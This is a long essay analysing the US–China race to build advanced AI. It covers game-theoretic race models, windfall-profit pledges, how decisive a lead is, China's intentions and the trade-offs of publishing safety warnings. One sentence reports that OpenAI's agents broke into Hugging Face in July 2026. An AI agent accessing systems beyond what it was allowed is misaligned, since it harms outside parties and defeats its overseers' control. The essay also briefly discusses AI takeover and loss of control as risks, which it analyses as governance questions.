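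The more dangerous a race is, the more optimistic the two governments can be about winning and still reach a deal. If the risk of disaster in a race were 40 percent instead of 20, the limit would rise to about 188 percent, and even a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would accept equal terms. If the risk were 8 percent, the limit would fall to about 105 percent. A government that thinks racing is no more dangerous than an agreement demands a share equal to its own chance of winning, so if both governments think this, any mutual optimism prevents a deal. Trump's doubts about the danger may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a deal than his belief that America leads.

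Rivals who disagree about the odds could still agree on precautions that don't change either side's chance of winning. If both think they have a 70 percent chance, a race with only a 5 percent risk of disaster is worth about 0.72 to each, compared with 0.61 for the dangerous one. They would not have to divide anything, but they would have to find a rule that both believe is neutral, and each government currently fears that a slowdown would favour the other.

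Even an offer can make agreement harder. When A proposes equal terms, B learns that A probably rates its own chance of winning below 64 percent. B may then become more confident and reject terms it would have accepted before the offer. A proposal from a third country would avoid this, because neither rival would have to reveal its doubts by proposing first.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal for an early agreement is for companies. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI firms promise, before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to donate a large part of any such profits. A longer report by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford suggests a threshold for these windfall profits of about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

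The proposed scale works like an income tax. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

Despite the sums involved, this promise was cheap in 2019 because a firm would probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a firm has a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits and would then owe the same sum every year forever. With future costs discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise costs about $649 million in present terms, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. A firm that put its chance at 30 percent would face a cost of more than $19 billion, even if the windfall were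 still four decades away. Companies that expect superintelligence within a few years would find the clause much more expensive to sign than in 2019.

Delay also creates a legal problem. Managers of American companies must act in the company's interest, and courts judge their donations by what they could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at only $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay at a company that size if anyone had known the outcome in advance. Similarly, shareholders could more easily challenge a pledge if the firm already expected to win when it made the pledge.

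O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall pledge mainly to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that the pledge could also make a race safer. It narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms have less reason to cut corners on safety.

Suppose enmity is again 0.8 and each firm pledges half the prize to causes that it values at 0.8 of a win. The winner gets 0.9 instead of 1, and the loser gets 0.5 instead of 0.2 because it too values the donations. The firms behave as if enmity had fallen from 0.8 to about 0.44. When everyone knows who leads, a lead that would have left a 50 percent risk of disaster leaves a 10 percent risk. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.45.

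These gains depend on which causes receive the donations. If the firms regarded the donations as worthless, the pledge would halve the prize and make nobody safer. Under Bova and colleagues' proposal, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. No firm then risks being the only one to give its profits away, but any firm can block the scheme by refusing to sign.

The model assumes that firms can divide the prize, which is true of profits, but power is harder to split, and governments fear domination more than lost revenue. China would not feel much safer if an American company with a decisive military technology gave half its earnings to charity. An agreement between states would have to limit what the winner may do with its power, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest when they argue for guaranteed individual rights.

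### Terms when the leader is known

If everyone knows who leads, the leader can pay the laggard to hold back. A single payment does not work well, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader pulls further ahead while the laggard waits, until the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will start racing before that point, and a leader that expects the laggard to do so will stop paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin.

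Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest offering technology in exchange for restraint. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with civilian nuclear power. In their model, two states add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Any discovery might win the race, but nobody knows in advance which one will. Research by either state sometimes causes an accident that harms both.

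Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both go back to racing. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard never falls so far behind that the leader can ignore it. The laggard gets useful technology without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

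Two rivals will often cooperate only if the gap between them is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, they cooperate only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a fair chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it prefers to keep its discoveries because it will probably win anyway. A deal can be easier to reach when losing would be more harmful, because the leader then has more reason to avoid even a small chance of defeat. When Stafford and Trager made losing less harmful in this example, the leader would not share its discoveries at any gap.

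This result complicates Amodei's plan to widen the American lead by withholding chips, because a wider lead could remove the United States' reason to offer China anything. In other versions of the model, a very wide gap ends the race because the laggard gives up, but only if ordinary advances in AI bring small enough benefits. If those advances are very profitable, the laggard keeps investing even with no hope of winning, and past a certain point no gap allows a deal. This last case is a serious possibility, since companies already sell AI on a huge scale.

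Even if the exchange works, it restrains only the laggard. The leader keeps developing the same dangerous technology, though it has less need to hurry. Stafford and Trager do not model how much either side spends on safety, so they cannot show that the leader would use the extra time to reduce the danger. The laggard also has to accept that it will lose. A government that expects to be subjugated if its rival wins would want a great deal of technology in return, possibly more than the leader could safely give.

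### Keeping the promise afterwards

The main objection to an early agreement is that one side will eventually learn that it accepted bad terms. In the example above, suppose a side agreed to equal terms and then learned it had a 90 percent chance of winning. Racing would be worth 0.74 to it, while keeping the agreement would be worth 0.57, so it would do better to race. It could also threaten to leave and demand 72 percent or more.

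Bova and colleagues are more hopeful about the Windfall Clause. They compare a clause that firms choose before a leader emerges with one that they choose after learning each other's capabilities. Firms rarely want to withdraw once they know who leads, and often they would accept a wider range of clauses than before. The leader gives up less under the clause than under the equal-terms agreement, because it pays only if it wins and doesn't have to accept an equal chance of the prize. If negotiators expect firms to learn who leads soon, they would do better to seek a windfall clause than an equal-terms agreement.

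A competitor is more tempted to break its promise after winning than after learning that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues concede that a firm with windfall profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal case against it, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the clause could stop a firm that deliberately ignored it. Patell and Guest found the same difficulty with American promises to rivals. A modest promise is safer, because a winner might not bother to break one that costs it 0.1 percent of a vastly larger economy but would have a strong motive to break one that costs half its profits.

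Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the winner's honesty. In the worked example, the loser still gets only 0.2, but each evenly matched side gains because the risk of disaster falls from 20 to 5 percent, and both are safer before anyone has won. So rivals who would never trust each other to share the prize could still gain from agreeing on precautions, if each can tell whether the other is taking them.

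A leader also has to consider that a rival that expects to lose might attack. Drexler's example is a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres across hundreds of kilometres. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning but believes that racing carries a further 23 percent risk of a ruinous attack, equal terms become about as good as racing. This risk gives a leader a selfish reason to keep an early bargain, but it also gives a rival that is behind a reason to exaggerate how desperate it is.

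Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes early deals to share resources between major powers as the most promising kind of early agreement and the hardest to bring about. It also recommends more thought about when a deal should become void. People who sign before they understand the technology may make serious mistakes and need a way to correct them. But a government that learns it is winning will also look for a way out, so a deal should allow withdrawal when the facts about the technology change, but not when the parties have only learned who is ahead.

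## The case that coming first is worth less than racers assume

Aschenbrenner wants America to win the race, and Bostrom and colleagues want the winner to share its gains, but they all expect those gains to be enormous. Other writers doubt this, arguing that the winning country might be unable to dominate anyone, might lose its lead within months, and would still face many of the same dangers as the loser. If they are right, racing is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own interests.

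Grace's distinction between people who are racing and incentives that reward racing also matters for whether rivals can agree. A rival that is racing by mistake might still change its mind. Yet Grace points out that people treat talk of a race as a reason to give up on coordination, because they assume that nothing will change their rivals' commitment to winning.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), gives the most detailed argument that racing is not worthwhile. They say the case for racing needs four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be too dangerous. Then they dispute the assumptions about decisive advantage and about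 a rival racing.

### How much a lead buys

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country may need a wide lead in AI capability to dominate a rival, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing often assume that a country whose AI reaches some threshold could dominate a rival just one level below. Military strength depends heavily on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has improved slowly, so a country with slightly better AI could not quickly use it to build a much stronger army.

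A wide gap is hard to open because rivals can close it in several ways. They can train their own models on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation, which is cheaper than making the same advances from scratch. A government can steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could keep out the best-funded state hackers. A rival that could not copy the leader might sabotage or bomb its data centres. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because knowledge about AI leaks so easily.

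These points have limits. A thief who steals a model still needs enough chips to run it, so American export controls could preserve part of a lead even after a theft. Companies may also improve their security, perhaps with the help of AI. Sabotage would prevent domination, but it would also bring two nuclear powers closer to war. Still, whatever would make an American lead fade would probably make a Chinese one fade too. Both countries would then have less reason to fear losing, and that fear is the main reason people give for racing.

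### Dangers that remain after winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. A system with the wrong goals could take over. Someone who controls an obedient system could use it to seize power. A rival could start a war to stop the leader. Repeated disruptions could wear down a society until it collapses. Competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer control their institutions. Solving alignment removes only the first of these. The others could come years after the first AGI, so building it first would not make a country safe.

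Most of these dangers call for laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time, as does technical work. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower progress in AI also slows their work. That is partly true, but much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and such a test is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails.

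*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) groups the dangers for governments into three kinds: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

Racing raises the risk of losing by giving the rival a reason to compete harder. At most one country can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to reach superintelligence first. An American sprint could therefore provoke China into racing and later overtaking the United States.

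The second risk grows because a race pushes armed forces to automate their decisions, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might also enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues admit that governments may be slow to attack a nuclear power over software they regard as science fiction. On this reasoning, Trump's dismissal of the danger makes a preventive war less likely, but it also makes him less careful about the third risk.

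The risk of losing control rises in a race because competitors spend less time and money on alignment and keep their work secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to object. It also depends on the least cautious competitor, since one developer that fails to control a superintelligence could ruin everyone.

The winner would also face a danger at home. Aschenbrenner fears that a foreign dictator with obedient robots could never be overthrown. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States. Laws and elections might prevent that, but a secret crash programme would weaken public oversight when the country most needed it.

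### Is China in this race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the country's leaders had not made it a national target. They argued that the government mainly wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. They said the real race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

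Official documents mostly fit this account, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In its latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The older AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not moved to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would probably require. Chinese developers also have less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

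The article is not an independent check, because its author wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The comparison of investment is also selective, since Zhipu is a start-up and a company like Alibaba can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. The heads of Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have all said they want to build AGI.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but deny that it has lost interest in AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes leading state-funded institutes that are looking for other routes to AGI, including embodied AI, which learns by acting in an environment. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's intentions, the believer's best evidence is that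 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of AGI as early as spring 2023. The sceptic replies that an earlier government AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small projects.

So the public record supports a narrower claim than Ó hÉigeartaigh's title suggests. China wants AGI, but its government does not appear to be running a crash programme to get there first, though public documents cannot rule out a secret one. Even without a crash programme, a government can refuse to slow down, as Xi reportedly did in September.

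Ó hÉigeartaigh also claims that talk of a race helps to create one. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Fear of a Chinese lead in AGI nevertheless became one of the reasons for the chip controls that the United States introduced in 2022. There is less evidence that such talk has changed China's behaviour. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan to win the race had made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it shows how hawks in each government could win arguments against cautious officials by quoting the other side's hawks.

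### Does a lead grow or fade?

Supporters of racing have a good reply to most of this. Leads in AI have faded while people did most of the research. If AI takes over that research, the company with the best models will also improve them fastest, and a lead of a few months could become too large to close.

Evidence from November 2026 makes this reply hard to dismiss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. This length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

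METR also examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which suggests that it thinks rivals could copy at least part of its lead.

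There are signs of a limit to how much AI can speed up the leader's research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If choosing what to research needs judgement that models lack, the leader will still need people to make those choices, which will slow its progress.

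Even if a leader's progress really does accelerate, its lead in time may not grow. Suppose companies A and B each make one unit of progress a month, and A is three units ahead. A's models then become good enough to double its pace. B reaches that level three months later and also doubles its pace, but by then A has gained six more units. B is still three months behind, though the gap in capability has doubled to six units. If B never got the speed-up, the gap would be 15 units a year after A's pace doubled.

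So far rivals seem to be matching the leaders' models within months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of earlier closed ones. On December 3 the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September. Mozilla favours open models, but Epoch AI's own estimate is similar, at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more to an army than general scores do. All these figures leave out models that the leading companies have not released, so they understate how far ahead the leaders are.

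The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla calculates that with a 4.4-month lead, the best closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the models behind them can, assuming that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be about 2.3. People who say the lead is stable and people who say it is growing may therefore be describing the same facts, the first group in months and the second in capability.

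The leader could try to stop rivals from catching up by keeping its best models to itself, so that nobody could buy them as research assistants or distil them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that cannot control its AI has no advantage. The racers are therefore right about the value of coming first only if AI research speeds up sharply, the leader keeps the benefit secret and secure, and it stays in control of what it builds. Nobody can rule that out, but Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt the last condition, and a race would make that condition harder to meet.

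### Why a smaller prize can be enough

Critics can argue against racing without showing that winning is worthless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that racers usually assume and change one payoff at a time. In every version, a country that restrains itself while its rival races gets a payoff of 0.

| Version of the game | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Best reply to restraint |
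|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | Race |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | Race |
| A lead is less decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | Either |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | Restrain |

The game becomes a trust dilemma when the prize for racing alone falls below the payoff from joint restraint. Making a joint race more dangerous is not enough by itself, because racing alone would still bring the best outcome. In the last version, a lone racer still does much better than its rival, 3 against 0, but worse than it would have done under joint restraint. A country should then restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one third. If racing alone were worth 4.5, that chance would have to be above two thirds.

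Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose these numbers to rank the outcomes, so the exact tie in the third version means little. The fourth version also assumes that countries can find workable forms of cooperation. Sharing safety methods is one form that needs little trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing alignment methods in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI.

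If a rival is certain to race, racing is still the better response in every version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in that case, partly because extinction might be much worse than defeat. A RAND model that weighs the advantage of coming first against shared dangers gives less reason for hope than theirs and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

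Even if a smaller prize still tempts governments to cheat, a smaller penalty can deter them. Suppose joint restraint is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 6. If cheats are always caught, any penalty above 1 is enough. If racing alone were worth 9, the penalty would have to exceed 4. Economic sanctions might deter a government that hoped for a few months' advantage, but hardly one that expected to rule the world.

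Companies may respond differently from governments. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models can now do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. If customers can soon get similar work done for much less, a company may have only a few months to profit from each advance. A lead that short is too brief to let the company dominate the world, but the company will have to keep racing to gain the next one.

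## Does knowing who leads make a race more dangerous?

Aschenbrenner expects a government that is unsure of its position in the race to hurry. In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors instead take the most precautions when they know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own. Later work finds that part of this result holds, but that the rest depends on how much luck the race involves.

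### A race in which caution costs speed

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which includes talent, computing power and everything else that helps it win except recklessness. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

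A team with capability 1.2 that takes full precautions scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 that takes none. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping precautions rarely decides the race when μ is 10, but it almost always does when μ is close to 0, and then no team takes any.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. As in the earlier examples, a team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. The losers never finish their systems, so only the winner can cause harm.

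### When nobody knows anything

In one version of the model, no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it, so they could not tell how much capability those resources gave them.

Since the n teams are in the same position, they all choose the same level of safety in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, we can consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

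The cut raises the team's score by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With two teams, the cut changes the result only if the rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/μ. The formula is the same for any number of teams. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, because the rival would have built its AI with the same level of safety. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

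The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. It wins those with probability 1/n, and the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε in each of them, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

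### When teams learn where they stand

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a strong team has a lot to lose from an unsafe victory because it will probably win anyway. A weak team will probably lose, so it risks little by neglecting safety. In equilibrium, s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

In the two-team example, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. A team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, still chooses 0.75, but any less capable team is less careful than it was when it didn't know its capability. One reason is that the scores are now closer together. Each team's score is c − c/2, or c/2, so cutting safety by ε is enough to overtake a rival with 2ε more capability, twice the gap it could overcome before. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5, and the risk of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

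If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead, d, over the nearest rival. To beat a leader with safety s, the rival must cut its own safety below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the rival, where e is enmity. These values are equal at s = d/e, and if the leader took more precautions than that, the rival would undercut it. The pledge in the Windfall Clause example made the race safer because lower enmity allows more safety with the same lead.

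With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. The average lead in the two-team example is 0.5. Safety cannot exceed 1, so any lead beyond 1 adds no safety. Average safety is therefore slightly below 0.5, and the risk is about 52 percent.

In this example, nearly all the added danger comes from teams learning about themselves, although people often take this model to show that rivals should not learn about each other. Learning about themselves raises the risk from 25 to 50 percent, and learning about the rival adds 2 more percentage points. The formulas give a different pattern in other cases.

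| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning without doing anything special, so it has less to lose from an unsafe victory, and ignorance offers little protection. Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every column, and it can make public knowledge slightly safer than private knowledge.

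The last row shows that secrecy between rivals matters most when μ is large. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, a disaster can happen even between two strong teams, as long as they are closely matched. As μ grows, it becomes much less likely that every team is weak, but close matches between the leading teams remain fairly common.

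Adding competitors can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because a larger field is more likely to contain a strong and careful winner. This holds only for a technology in which ability matters far more than corner-cutting. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models competing firms and finds a critical number above which they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

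### Why ignorance does not last

In the two-team example, the race is worth 0.375 to each team if neither knows either team's capability, 0.25 if each knows only its own, and 0.24 if both capabilities are public. Before the race, both teams would therefore agree to remain ignorant of their capabilities.

But each team would also like to cheat by secretly measuring its own capability. If its rival stays ignorant and keeps its safety at 0.75, the cheating team can take more precautions when it is strong and fewer when it is weak, which raises its expected payoff from 0.375 to about 0.41. If both teams do this and expect it of each other, each ends up with 0.25. The choice to measure is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. In any case, no company could run its business without testing its own models.

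AI companies in 2026 know far more about their own abilities than researchers did in 2013, though they still don't know how hard it is to build superintelligence. The safest column of the table, in which competitors don't know even their own strength, is therefore mostly unavailable. The practical choice is between a race in which competitors know only their own strength and one in which they know everyone's.

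### Adding luck

In the model above, the highest score wins for certain. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same trade-off between safety and speed but let a state with a lower score win by luck. They model two states, and the chance that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

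Here exp is the exponential function, the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, and m is decisiveness. If m is 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the states do. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 65 percent of the time when m is 6 and 99 percent of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

A race is usually more dangerous when decisiveness is higher, meaning that a small lead does more to determine who wins. When a tiny lead is enough to win, a state has a strong reason to accept the extra risk of cutting corners, but it has little reason to do so if cutting corners barely improves its chances.

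Making capabilities public reduces the pressure to cut corners if states discover that they are far apart, but increases it if they discover that they are close. The increase can be large, as when two states know they are exactly level. If either state cuts its safety level s by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is the level of enmity. The expected loss from the cut is ε/2, because each state would have won half the time anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(em). With e = 0.9 and m = 6, each state chooses a safety level of 0.37, and the risk of disaster is 63 percent.

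Now suppose one state is known to be ahead by 0.8 in capability. The same calculation for unequal rivals gives a safety level of about 0.86 for the leader and 0.29 for the laggard. The leader wins four times in five, so the risk falls to about 25 percent. The leader is more careful than when the two were level, while the laggard is a little more reckless. The race is safer mainly because the laggard seldom wins.

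Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). If m falls by half, two states that know they are level double their precautions, up to the maximum. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because each expects a wider gap and a small change in m barely affects its chances. A lower m also gives luck a larger role, so weak and careless states win more often. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the order switches when m is 6.

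Even well above that point, secrecy may not help much. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of just under 50 percent in this case whether knowledge is private or public, and 20 percent if nobody knows anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, at any level of decisiveness, total ignorance is never riskier than private knowledge.

### Which kind of race is AI?

Nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off, and high near the end. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once scientists had narrowed that range, extra effort became much more likely to produce a result.

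The United States and China might also disagree about m. If one government believes the other sees the race as highly decisive, it expects that rival to cut corners, which gives it a reason to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could add to the danger in this way. They also cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that forecast look far too slow, but exaggerated claims about what a small lead is worth could still make the race more dangerous.

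The model implies that if Trump is right that decisiveness is high, and the race is close, publishing a reliable ranking of the competitors would make the race more dangerous. Kreps's case for faster development depends on governments seeing how far their rivals have got. Such openness is safer if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a small lead does little to decide the outcome, so people who think a small lead means victory have more reason to fear it.

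Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI company can do harm without winning anything. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because some of the benefit of its care goes to its rival and its own care no longer protects it fully. In the two-team example with total ignorance and no luck, if both sides' precautions count equally, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the risk of disaster rises from 25 to 62.5 percent.

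A large gap may also reduce the risk less than these results suggest. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find that a moderately hostile laggard will use a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A government that regards its rival's victory as a catastrophe might use the technology while still behind.

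### When the truth does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as a special case. The information in their model does harm only by changing what competitors think they can gain by being careless, and it contains no instructions for building anything.

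The "unveiling hazard" in Bostrom's list applies to agreements, because some markets and policies work only while people share a veil of ignorance. In insurance, for example, the lucky pay for the unlucky, and selfish people join because they don't know which group they are in. If everyone learned in advance who would fall ill, the healthy would leave. An early agreement on AI faces the same danger once a leader emerges.

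Bostrom also explains why a country that is far ahead might want to slow its own research. If it cannot keep a weapon secret for more than about one generation, developing new generations faster means its rival also gets them faster. The gap stays the same, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. This argument fails if the leader can keep its secrets, and it does not apply to a country that fears it is behind.

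### Choosing what to reveal

In both race models, competitors cannot choose what their rivals know, but real companies decide every week what to publish. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. This warned people to fix their systems, but it also revealed the model's abilities to competitors. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

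*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can either warn the public or stay silent. A warning lets other people defend themselves, which also helps the laboratory because an accident would harm it too. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. That hurts an advanced laboratory more, because it has a lead to lose.

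In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If every laboratory with such a finding issued a warning, the rival would always speed up. Advanced laboratories expect this, so only 18 percent of them issue a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. A warning then implies a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings.

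Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings can backfire. More of them will speak, but the rival will also be more likely to speed up in response to each warning, and above a certain reward the extra speed does more harm than the warnings prevent. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in the model, because a laboratory whose only benefit is that lower risk would not accept the drawbacks of issuing a warning if the rival's response cancelled the benefit.

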